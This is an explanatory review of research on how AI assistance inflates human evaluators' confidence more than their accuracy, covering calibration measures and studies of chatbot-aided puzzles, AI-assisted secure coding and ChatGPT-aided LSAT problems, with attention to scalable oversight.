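# When AI assistance raises evaluators' confidence faster than their accuracy

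## What it means for confidence to outrun accuracy

When people use an AI system to help solve or check something, their confidence often rises more than their accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those working alone solved 46% and put their confidence at 65%. Those who could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had set up to be wrong about half the time, solved roughly 51% and put their confidence at 77%, a gain of about five points in accuracy and almost twelve in confidence.

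An *evaluator* is a person who decides whether an output (an answer, a claim, a piece of code) is correct or acceptable. The *assistant* is the AI system that helps them decide, and the *evaluated model* is the AI system that produced the output. These can be the same system, as when someone asks a chatbot to defend the answer it has just given. In many experiments, including Shaw and Nave's, people solve a problem themselves and act as evaluators only when deciding whether to adopt the assistant's answer. Such results may only partly apply to reviewing, because a solver often has their own answer to compare with the assistant's, which a reviewer may lack.

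Reviewing is the harder case for *scalable oversight*, which means methods for letting people reliably judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. These methods usually give the evaluator AI help, such as a model that writes critiques or a pair of models that argue opposite sides. The help has to improve the verdicts, but evaluators also have to be able to tell which of their verdicts might still be wrong, because a reviewer with a hundred outputs to judge in one afternoon won't check each of them twice. She uses her own sense of certainty to decide which outputs to approve, which to recheck and which to escalate to a colleague.

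Studies outside AI have found that people check less when they feel more confident. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), participants judged coloured displays and could ask to see a display again. They asked less often in conditions where they felt more confident, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy and response time. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) found that physicians who felt confident in their initial diagnosis searched for less information, read it with more bias and changed the diagnosis less often. Neither study shows what happens when something inflates confidence artificially, and *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) notes that there is little direct evidence on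 that question.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Suppose an evaluator gives $N$ verdicts. Let $f_i$ be the confidence attached to verdict $i$, written as a probability between 0 and 1, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *overconfidence gap* is mean confidence minus the share of right verdicts:

$$G = \bar f - \bar c$$

Multiplied by 100, it comes out in percentage points.

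*Calibration* is a stricter standard. Of the verdicts held at 80%, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Someone can have a small gap and still fall well short of this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer machine-generated yes/no reasoning questions without AI help. The participants were right 66% of the time at an average confidence of 70%, a gap of only 4 points. But when they declared themselves 100% sure they were right 81% of the time, and their 50:50 guesses came out right 54% of the time. So the mild average hides a 19-point error in exactly the answers that nobody would go back to. To put a number on calibration, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and average the squared distance between each group's confidence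 $f_j$ and its share of right answers $\bar c_j$:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} N_j\,(f_j - \bar c_j)^2$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of answers in group $j$, and zero is a perfect score.

*Discrimination* is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of right verdicts with confidence above a cut-off, such as 70%, against the share of wrong verdicts above it, as the cut-off moves through the whole scale. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives this interpretation for an AI system's confidence, and it holds equally for a person's. An area of 0.5 means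 that confidence separates right from wrong verdicts no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

Good calibration and good discrimination can each occur without the other. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who gives 90% to each of her right answers and 80% to each of her wrong ones, and who is right 60% of the time. Her average confidence exceeds her accuracy by 26 points, yet her ROC area is 1, and rechecking every answer below 85% would catch all her mistakes. Someone who says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor couldn't use that person's confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

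The ROC area should be interpreted carefully in studies of AI help because it depends on how hard the task is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large data sets of two-choice tasks and found that the area rises steeply as the task gets easier. An assistant that makes a task easier could therefore raise the area without making anyone a better judge of their own answers. Rahnev also split each person's trials in half and correlated the two scores. The correlation averaged only 0.42 across the measures with 50 trials, compared with 0.86 with 100 trials. Seven puzzles per person, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, can show discrimination for a whole group but give almost no information about one individual.

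The *Brier score* combines all of this in one number, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. Fleming and Lau give the standard way to take it apart:

$$B = \bar c\,(1-\bar c) + C - R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\,(\bar c_j - \bar c)^2$$

The first term depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. $C$ is the calibration error defined earlier. $R$, the *resolution*, is larger when the evaluator's success rate differs more across confidence levels. Because the three terms can change separately, higher accuracy can improve the Brier score even when calibration gets worse.

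None of these measures shows which mistakes an evaluator makes, and for oversight a wrongly approved output is usually the costly one. The *error-catch rate* isolates it:

$$E = \frac{\text{wrong outputs the evaluator rejects}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, an evaluator who approves every answer has an accuracy of 90% and an error-catch rate of zero. The error-catch rate should be reported with the share of right answers that the evaluator rejects, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

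*Over-reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. A person can do this while feeling quite unsure, so studies that record only how often people follow wrong advice measure over-reliance but not confidence.

### Three different questions about confidence

Experimenters can ask after every item how likely that answer is to be right, which supports all the formulas above, or ask once at the end how many items the person got right. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* accepts either method as a test of calibration, and either is enough to calculate the overconfidence gap. But an estimate of the total does not measure discrimination. A person who guesses 14 out of 20 and scores 14 has a gap of zero, but may still have been certain about the six wrong answers. Fleming and Lau make the general point that a single overall rating cannot separate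 a habit of giving high ratings from an inability to tell good answers from bad. Shaw and Nave's 65% and 77% are overall ratings of this kind. They collected confidence item by item only in their third experiment.

The remaining option is to ask people how good their work is, for instance how strongly they agree that their code is secure. A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so we can't subtract accuracy from it to get a gap in percentage points. We can still compare groups. If people with an assistant rate their work higher than people without one, but their work does worse on an independent test, then confidence and quality have moved in opposite directions.

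### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives 100 verdicts alone and then 100 with an AI assistant, and reports the same confidence for every verdict within a batch.

| | Right verdicts | Confidence | Overconfidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 of 100 | 65% | 5 points | 0.2425 |
| With help | 70 of 100 | 85% | 15 points | 0.2325 |
| With help, surer still | 70 of 100 | 90% | 20 points | 0.2500 |

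In the first row, each of the 60 right verdicts has a squared error of $(0.65-1)^2 = 0.1225$ and each of the 40 wrong ones has a squared error of $0.65^2 = 0.4225$, so the Brier score, which is the average over all 100, is 0.2425. With help, accuracy rises by ten points and the Brier score improves, but the overconfidence gap triples. A researcher who reports only accuracy and the Brier score would call the assistant a success and miss the increase in overconfidence.

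With constant confidence $f$ and accuracy $a$, the resolution term vanishes and the Brier score reduces to

$$B = a(1-a) + (f-a)^2$$

Going from 60 to 70 right verdicts lowers the first part from 0.24 to 0.21. The wider gap between confidence and accuracy raises the second part from 0.0025 to 0.0225, so the total improves only slightly, from 0.2425 to 0.2325. That improvement would disappear at a confidence of about 88%, and at 90% the evaluator would score worse than without help, despite ten more right verdicts.

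The harm done when confidence outruns accuracy depends on how people act on their confidence. Suppose the evaluator rechecks any verdict held with less than 80% confidence. Working alone at 65% confidence, the evaluator rechecks all 100 verdicts, including the 40 errors. With assistance, confidence rises to 85%, so the evaluator rechecks none of the verdicts and misses all 30 errors. The rule is crude, and real evaluators' confidence varies from case to case, but in general assistance can reduce the number of errors while increasing the number that nobody rechecks.

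Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an economic model. If a person's payoff depends only on how often they are right, overconfidence does no harm and AI help makes them better off. But if they must also decide how much to invest based on an answer, an overconfident person invests too much, and the loss can exceed the gain from the extra accuracy.

### Three patterns

Confidence can outrun accuracy while both rise. Sun and colleagues found this in a second experiment, where participants answered a question, stated how likely they were to be right, and then saw a language model's answer and could revise. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Confidence rose by more, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when participants saw the answer alone and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Someone who values right answers above all might reasonably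 accept the added overconfidence in exchange for the gain in accuracy.

Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. In the same experiment, when the model's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, the low end of its range, seeing its answer did not raise participants' accuracy at all, but their overconfidence still rose substantially.

The worst case is confidence rising while accuracy falls. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, when no money was at stake, participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 29.6 on a 100-point scale. With AI available, they answered 10% correctly, with an average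 confidence of 75.9, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under 2 points to about 66.

### What a study needs to show any of them

A study needs a randomly assigned comparison group that works without the AI. People are often overconfident even without AI. Shaw and Nave's unaided participants overrated themselves by almost 20 points, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy among AI users does not by itself show that the AI caused it. Comparing people who chose to open the chatbot with people who did not doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. In Shaw and Nave's data, those who trusted AI more consulted it more. If participants answer once before and once after seeing the AI's answer, the comparison group also needs to answer twice. Sun and colleagues included this step, which rules out the possibility that simply thinking again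 made people surer.

Confidence and accuracy also have to be measured on the same items, which takes care when people may decline to answer. In the film experiment just described, unaided participants withheld an answer on 17% of the questions and participants with AI on 1%, so scoring only the answers people gave would compare different sets of questions. Asking about confidence may also change the behaviour being studied. Marcoccia and colleagues saw fewer withheld answers in that experiment than in their earlier ones and suspected that the confidence question had prompted people to guess, so they dropped it from the next experiment.

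Finally, the study has to establish how often the AI was wrong, because the same people with the same habits can produce any of the three patterns depending on that number. Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough calculation. Participants with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. If $p$ is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, their overall accuracy is

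$$0.710\,p + 0.315\,(1-p)$$

Aided accuracy equals the unaided 45.8% when $p$ is about 0.36. Below that, help lowers accuracy. Between 0.36 and about 0.66, help raises accuracy, but by less than the 11.7 points that confidence rose in the experiment. Above 0.66, accuracy would rise more than confidence, and the overconfidence gap would shrink. The calculation assumes that people follow the chatbot as readily, and feel as sure, whatever its record. That is probably too simple over long use, though Shaw and Nave found no significant drop in confidence among participants who had faced more faulty puzzles. An experiment with an AI that is nearly always wrong can thus show that confidence fails to track the quality of advice, but not how large the gap would be with an assistant that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, where it remains untested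 whether mostly correct advice would reduce "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

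## Programmers who wrote less secure code and rated it safer

Insecure code often works. A form that saves a visitor's name to a database can pass every ordinary test even if an attacker could delete the records by typing a database command into the name field. To find the flaw, a programmer has to know what to look for. An assistant that produces working code can therefore leave a programmer feeling finished when the code is no safer than before, or less safe.

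Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, measured how secure people's code was and how secure they believed it was. They recruited 54 people and kept 47, after excluding those who failed a screening question or quit. About 85% were students and the rest wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned participants, with two-to-one odds, to work with an AI assistant (33 people) or without one (14). The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text or code it receives. Participants in the AI group typed prompts into a side window and could copy the output into their program. Both groups could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were security-related.

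### Five tasks and their grades

Participants saw six short tasks in random order. The researchers dropped one, displaying a user's text in a browser window, because its wording was too vague. To grade the other five, two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. They used the ranking to define secure, partially secure and insecure for each task. For example, a function counted as partially secure if it blocked ".." in a file path (which moves up a folder) but not symbolic links (files that redirect to another location). Two raters then graded each answer. Their agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

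The table gives the share of fully secure answers. The counts follow from the published percentages and the group sizes.

| Task | What a secure answer needed | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | A sound cipher, correct padding, and a check that nobody has altered the message | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message with a given key (Python) | A sound signature scheme and good randomness | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
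| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | Protection against both ".." and symbolic links | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | Protection against SQL injection, the attack on the name field described above | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | No overflows or crashes, and checks for failed library calls | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

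Over all five tasks, 31 of the 165 answers written with the assistant were secure (19%), compared with 22 of the 70 written without it (31%). The harm was clearest in encryption, where 17 of the 33 assisted participants wrote code classed as insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 who worked alone. The assisted group also used trivial ciphers more often, such as ones that swap each letter for another.

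The assisted group did better on security in the C task, but its seven secure answers are weak evidence for the assistant because none of them did what the task asked. One left out the commas, three printed the number instead of returning it, and three did not work at all. Perry and colleagues note that solving an easier version of the problem left fewer chances to make a security mistake.

### How firm the security result is

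The abstract states that people with the assistant "wrote significantly less secure code". The statistics are less settled than that.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much having the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, controlling for whether a person had taken a security class, whether they were a student, and how long they had programmed. They ran the analysis once per task and applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold, since running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. The difference between groups did not meet that threshold on any task. Encryption came closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01. With all tasks pooled, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the customary 0.05.

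The paper's significant results come from separate tests on particular kinds of mistake or grade, and some are fragile. In the signing task, 1 of 33 answers was secure in one group and 3 of 14 in the other. Perry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07.

In the database task, the share of unaided participants whose code was open to SQL injection is 7% in the text but 21% in the results table. With only 14 unaided participants, those figures mean one person and three people. The reported p-value of 0.041 matches one person; with three, it would be about 0.31. The table is probably right, because 43% of unaided participants wrote correct, secure code and 21% wrote correct, insecure code, which adds up to the 64% given in the text for correct answers.

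Still, the results were in the same direction on four of the five tasks, and the encryption difference is large. It is reasonable to believe that this assistant made these people's code less secure, but the estimated size of the effect deserves little weight.

### What the programmers believed about their code

For each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" on a Likert scale from disagreement to agreement. On all five tasks, the assisted group agreed more strongly on average than the unaided group. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, this comparison best supports the claim that AI help raised people's confidence that their code was secure.

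Perry and colleagues also compare people whose answers were insecure. In the encryption task, those who had used the assistant gave an average rating of 3.5, and those who had worked alone gave an average of 2.0. Only two unaided participants wrote insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 is presumably the average of two ratings. The comparison also loses the benefit of random assignment. The two people who failed on their own may have been unusually weak at encryption and known it, whereas the 17 who failed with the assistant probably included some who would have succeeded alone.

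The study's assisted group also rated the statement "I trusted the AI to produce secure code". In the directory task, people with insecure solutions averaged 4.0 and people with secure solutions averaged 1.5. In the signing task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, but the 1.0 comes from one person, the only assisted participant who wrote a secure signature function. These ratings measure trust in the assistant, which is easy to mistake for confidence in the code. A person could trust the assistant very little and still feel sure of code she had checked herself.

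These are all scale ratings, so they give a direction but no overconfidence gap in percentage points. The statement about security also combines two beliefs, that the program works and that it is secure. Someone whose program doesn't run can disagree that they "solved this task securely" without having any view about security, so help that gets more programs running could raise the ratings on its own. That explanation doesn't fit the encryption task well, because a smaller share of the assisted group wrote fully correct code (67% against 79%), though people may have thought their code worked when it didn't. In fact, on four of the five tasks, assisted participants with incorrect answers rated them as more correct than unaided participants with incorrect answers did.

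### Trust, copying and prompts

One assisted participant had been programming for 44 years but had never taken a security class. He asked the assistant for a signing function and got correct but insecure code that was missing one import line. He used the error messages to work out which library he needed, wrote tests to check that the function worked, and submitted it when they passed. He had worked as a careful programmer would, but his tests could not have detected the security flaw.

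Other participants gave their reasons for trusting the assistant. One said that it "used library functions". Another, who was weak in JavaScript, trusted the assistant's JavaScript more than their own. A third couldn't remember a requirement for the key and decided to trust the AI and test later. The code's fluent, finished look may also have reassured them.

In the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs directly into their program, compared with 9% for those with experience. The figures were 25% and 7% in the database task, and nearly the same for both groups in the signing task. Of the secure answers, 87% involved substantial edits to the assistant's output.

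Copying code was a security problem before AI assistants existed. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini and developer experience, describes a laboratory study of 54 Android developers. Those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. But the paper also cites an experiment on password storage in which copying and pasting improved security. The effect of copying therefore depends on the quality of the source, which the programmers who most need to borrow code are often least able to judge.

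How participants prompted the assistant was also associated with how secure their code was. Only 1% of the prompts in the Codex experiment mentioned security or safety. About 62% of users based a new prompt on the assistant's earlier output, but this was much less common among prompts that led to secure answers. Participants could also raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. In the encryption task, 70% of those who left it unchanged wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of those who changed it. Perry and colleagues think temperature itself might matter, but they also say that people who are more comfortable with programming tools may both explore the settings and write safer code. The experiment didn't assign participants to prompting styles, so it can't separate these explanations.

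### A smaller effect in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a much milder conclusion about security. They split 58 programmers, nearly all students, evenly into groups with and without an AI assistant and gave them two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list. The list was a *linked list*, in which each item holds the memory address of the next, and in C programmers must manage those addresses themselves. The assistant, OpenAI's code-cushman-001, showed short completions in grey text as people typed.

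Three of the researchers read the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and labelled every security bug they found. They then divided the number of bugs by the number of lines of code. The assisted group had fewer bugs per line on every version of this measure, and up to 22% fewer severe ones. Because the samples were small, the researchers tested only whether they could rule out that the assistant raised the rate of severe bugs by more than 10%. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). In their abstract, they conclude that language models do not introduce new security risks, a much stronger claim than a test with a 10% allowance can support.

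Counting bugs per line also favours whoever writes more code, and the assisted group wrote about 13% more on average. Counting per function instead gives 2.21 severe bugs with the assistant and 2.09 without it, so the assisted group's small advantage becomes a small disadvantage. The researchers also found that the assisted group wrote about 60% of its code by hand and that this part contained 63% of its bugs, so the assistant's suggestions were about as buggy as the programmers' own work.

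The two experiments disagree less than their abstracts suggest. The one C task in Perry and colleagues' study also showed no clear harm. The kinds of bugs that Sandoval and colleagues counted, such as failing to check that a memory address is valid before using it, were widespread in both of their groups, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. When encrypting or signing a message, however, the outcome can depend on one choice of library or cipher, and a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion there fails the whole task. Perry and colleagues also graded whole answers as secure or not, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws in code that nearly always had some. Differences in the assistants and the time allowed could also have contributed.

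*Lost at C* bears on the earlier finding about code security, but it cannot show whether assisted programmers were overconfident, because its results include no ratings of how secure participants thought their code was. Its exit questionnaire collected background information.

### Professionals with a newer assistant

Both of those assistants are no longer in use. *Insecure by design?*, a paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues published in *Computers & Security* in January 2026, warns that developers overtrust AI-written code. It is a briefing on risks and remedies and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence on confidence comes partly from the Codex experiment and partly from interviews from 2024 by Klemmer and colleagues, in which developers were more confident that they could catch flaws in AI output than their performance warranted. Such interviews have no comparison group of developers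 working without AI.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the Codex experiment. The researchers used a freelancing site to hire 44 professional developers with at least a year of Java experience. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers balanced which task came first and which was done with Copilot. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to make a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, using Google's authorization system to get the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would judge their code for security as well as function.

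Copilot made the developers much more productive. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 produced working code with it, taking 23 minutes on average. Without it, 10 of 22 did, and they averaged 62 minutes. Everyone finished the connection task, but those with Copilot took about half as long.

Copilot made little difference to security. Two reviewers checked the code against a list of known misuses and found that no program was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, every developer left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server the program is contacting. Eighteen developers with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated protocol or failed to specify a safe one. Two developers without Copilot and one with it turned off certificate checking entirely.

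This study did measure perceived security. After each task, developers rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Mousavi and colleagues counted the two disagreeing answers as recognition that the code was insecure:

| Task | Developers who recognised insecurity, with Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 1 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
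| Gmail access | 2 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

The difference is in the same direction as in the Codex experiment, but it amounts to two people in one task and three in the other. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value above 0.4 for each task, so chance could easily explain it. The wording can also mislead, because more than half of the unaided developers in the Gmail task had no fully working program, which is reason enough to disagree that they had solved the task securely.

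The finding that confidence was high in both conditions is better supported. Even without AI, developers did not rate their code as insecure in 36 of 44 cases, although some may have chosen the neutral midpoint. Because every program failed the security standard, the study can't show whether developers were more confident in their better work. The standard was demanding, since a single missing safeguard was enough to fail.

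The developers' prompts suggest that their lack of worry made their code less secure. Seven of the 44 mentioned security to Copilot, but five of those had copied the wording of the task. One of the other two asked for a security review, received several recommendations and stopped without acting on them. The researchers later added a request to 38 of the saved conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an unsafe or unspecified protocol and 42% of the missing certificate checks, but it gave no help with several of the Gmail flaws. So Copilot could have fixed a good share of the connection errors if the developers had been doubtful enough to ask, but anyone who did ask could have been falsely reassured when it didn't mention the remaining flaws.

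*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) looks at how such habits form. It combines interviews with observed coding sessions for 15 professional engineers, some of whom learned their trade before AI assistants were widely available and some of whom have always worked with them. The study can uncover changes in when engineers think about security, but it can't measure a rise in confidence because all of them used AI during the sessions, leaving no unaided sessions for comparison.

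There is little evidence on how current coding tools affect programmers' beliefs about the security of their code. The Copilot experiment used a model from 2024, and the developers still assembled the program themselves from completions and chat answers. Many tools now plan a change, edit several files and run the tests with little human input. Programmers using them write less and approve more, so they act more like reviewers, a role that neither the Codex experiment nor the Copilot one tested. Newer models may also make fewer security mistakes, which would make the same level of confidence more justified but give programmers even less reason to reread the code that contains the remaining flaws.

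## Test-takers who scored higher with ChatGPT and overestimated their scores

On a test with an answer key, researchers can compare how well people think they did with how well they actually did. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study without AI, but overestimated their own scores by almost four points. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. That title is fair, but the results don't show that ChatGPT caused the overestimation, because a group the researchers recruited to work without AI overestimated by just as much.

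### Twenty problems and a chat window

In Study 1, 246 participants saw each of 20 problems next to a ChatGPT window and had to send at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they guessed how many problems they had got right.

The test-takers who used ChatGPT got an average of 13.0 problems right. The comparison sample, 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested without AI for a 2021 paper, averaged 9.45 on the same problems. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so people using it did slightly worse than they would have by submitting its answers unread.

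On average, participants guessed that they had got 16.5 questions right, an overestimate of 3.5 questions (rounded up to four in the abstract), or almost 18 percentage points. The best participants scored 16, so the average guess was higher than anyone's score.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was typically about 0.6. For 36 of the 246 participants, it was no better than chance, though 20 answers per person are too few to say much about any individual.

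Participants already thought highly of ChatGPT before they began. They expected to get 16.0 of the 20 problems right with it and 11.6 without it. After they worked through the problems, the first estimate rose by only half a point and the second didn't change. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, about four more than it did. (A few people must have typed numbers above 20, but groups without such outliers also averaged about 18.) People who mostly adopt ChatGPT's answers will misjudge their own scores by about as much as they misjudge ChatGPT's.

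### How people used ChatGPT

In a statement titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University, which led the research, says most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Robin Welsch, a professor on the team, describes this as blind trust. The preprint doesn't give the share of problems on which people sent a single prompt, but the researchers logged 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a problem, or about 2.4 each, which is more than the claim suggests. A minority who sent many prompts could explain the difference, as could people who pasted one problem in several pieces.

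There is better evidence that people copied. About three quarters of the prompts closely matched the text of the problems. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% of people described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 13% described it as a partner, and 22% said they worked out their own answer first and then used ChatGPT to check it.

All three groups probably averaged about 13. The preprint's table lists only 10.5 for the people who checked their own answers, which would suggest that working independently hurt their scores, but that group's 53 whole-number scores cannot average exactly 10.5. The 13.3 in the row below does fit a group of 53, so the table probably has the two rows swapped. The people who checked their own answers overestimated their scores by 3.0 points, those who relied heavily on ChatGPT by 3.8, and those who treated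 it as a partner by 5.1. Because people chose their own approach, these differences don't show that checking makes anyone better at judging their score.

### Knowing about AI did not help

Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a three-part questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. In Study 1, people who rated their technical understanding higher guessed higher scores (a correlation of 0.17) but did not score higher (−0.06), so they overestimated their scores more (0.21). In Study 2, which had a new sample, the correlations were almost the same (0.18, −0.04 and 0.20).

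The effect is small. A person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by about 0.8 points more than an average person in Study 1, and 0.65 points more in Study 2. The other two parts of the questionnaire had weaker links to overestimation, only one of which was statistically significant. In Study 2, people with more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

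In the Aalto University statement, Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This goes further than the data, because the questionnaire measures what people say they know, and someone who rates their own knowledge generously may rate their own test score generously too. The researchers could not check for this because they did not give the questionnaire to the unaided group in Study 2. Still, the results are a reason not to expect general knowledge about AI to fix overestimation.

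### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, while the strongest overestimate themselves little or even underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Dolan (2025) writes in a news article about the study, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

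In the raw scores from Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated their results by more than the 22 people who scored 16. The lowest scorers averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 points. Those who scored 16 guessed 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7.

The researchers base their claim on a statistical model, which makes sense because a score on 20 problems depends partly on luck. The lowest-scoring group includes people who had an unlucky day, and they will look overconfident if they guess their usual score. Sorting people by score can therefore produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern even if weak performers have no special trouble judging themselves.

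The model gives each person $i$ a hidden skill $\theta_i$ and uses it to predict both their score and their guess:

$$\text{score}_i \sim \text{Binomial}\big(20,\ \Phi(\theta_i)\big)$$

$$\text{guess}_i \sim \text{Binomial}\left(20,\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + b}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns skill into a probability of getting a problem right, with a skill of 0 meaning 50%. A positive bias $b$ raises everyone's guess. When $\sigma$, which the researchers call metacognitive noise, is above 1, guesses vary less than skill does and move towards 10 out of 20, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones may guess too low. The researchers count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if $b$ is above 0 and $\sigma$ is above 1.

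| Group | Bias $b$ | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Jansen's sample, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 |

Suppose one person usually gets 8 problems right and another usually gets 16. With the values for Jansen's sample, the model predicts that they will guess their scores to be about 10 and 14.5, so the weaker person overestimates and the stronger one underestimates. With the Study 1 values for ChatGPT users, it predicts guesses of about 11.5 and 18, so both overestimate.

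In this sense the pattern disappeared in Study 1. Study 2 is less conclusive because the 95% interval for $\sigma$ among ChatGPT users (0.93 to 1.36) overlaps the unaided group's (1.18 to 1.96).

A $\sigma$ near 1 also doesn't mean that people knew how well they had done. The correlation between guesses and scores was only 0.32 in Study 1. ChatGPT had made the scores more similar, with more than half the participants getting 14, 15 or 16, so there was less difference in performance to notice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled and still unaware of their performance.

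### Did ChatGPT cause the overestimation?

Everyone in Study 1 used ChatGPT, so the comparison group is Jansen's sample. The researchers report the fitted model's bias for that sample but not the average guess, which can be roughly estimated from the model. At the sample's average score of 9.45, the model predicts a guess of about 10.7, an overestimate of little more than one point. The same calculation for the unaided group in Study 2 gives 13.6, which matches that group's actual average guess. By this estimate, ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by nearly three times as much as Jansen's participants.

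But those participants were in a different study, and people's guesses about themselves can depend on how researchers recruit them and word the questions. Study 2 therefore included its own comparison group. The researchers recruited 500 people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without, and promised both groups a £0.50 bonus for accurately guessing their score.

| Study 2 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
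|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| Average ROC area | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points, almost exactly as much as in Study 1. Test-takers overestimated their scores by practically the same amount with and without ChatGPT. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.9 points lower with ChatGPT to 0.7 points higher, so a large increase in overestimation is unlikely.

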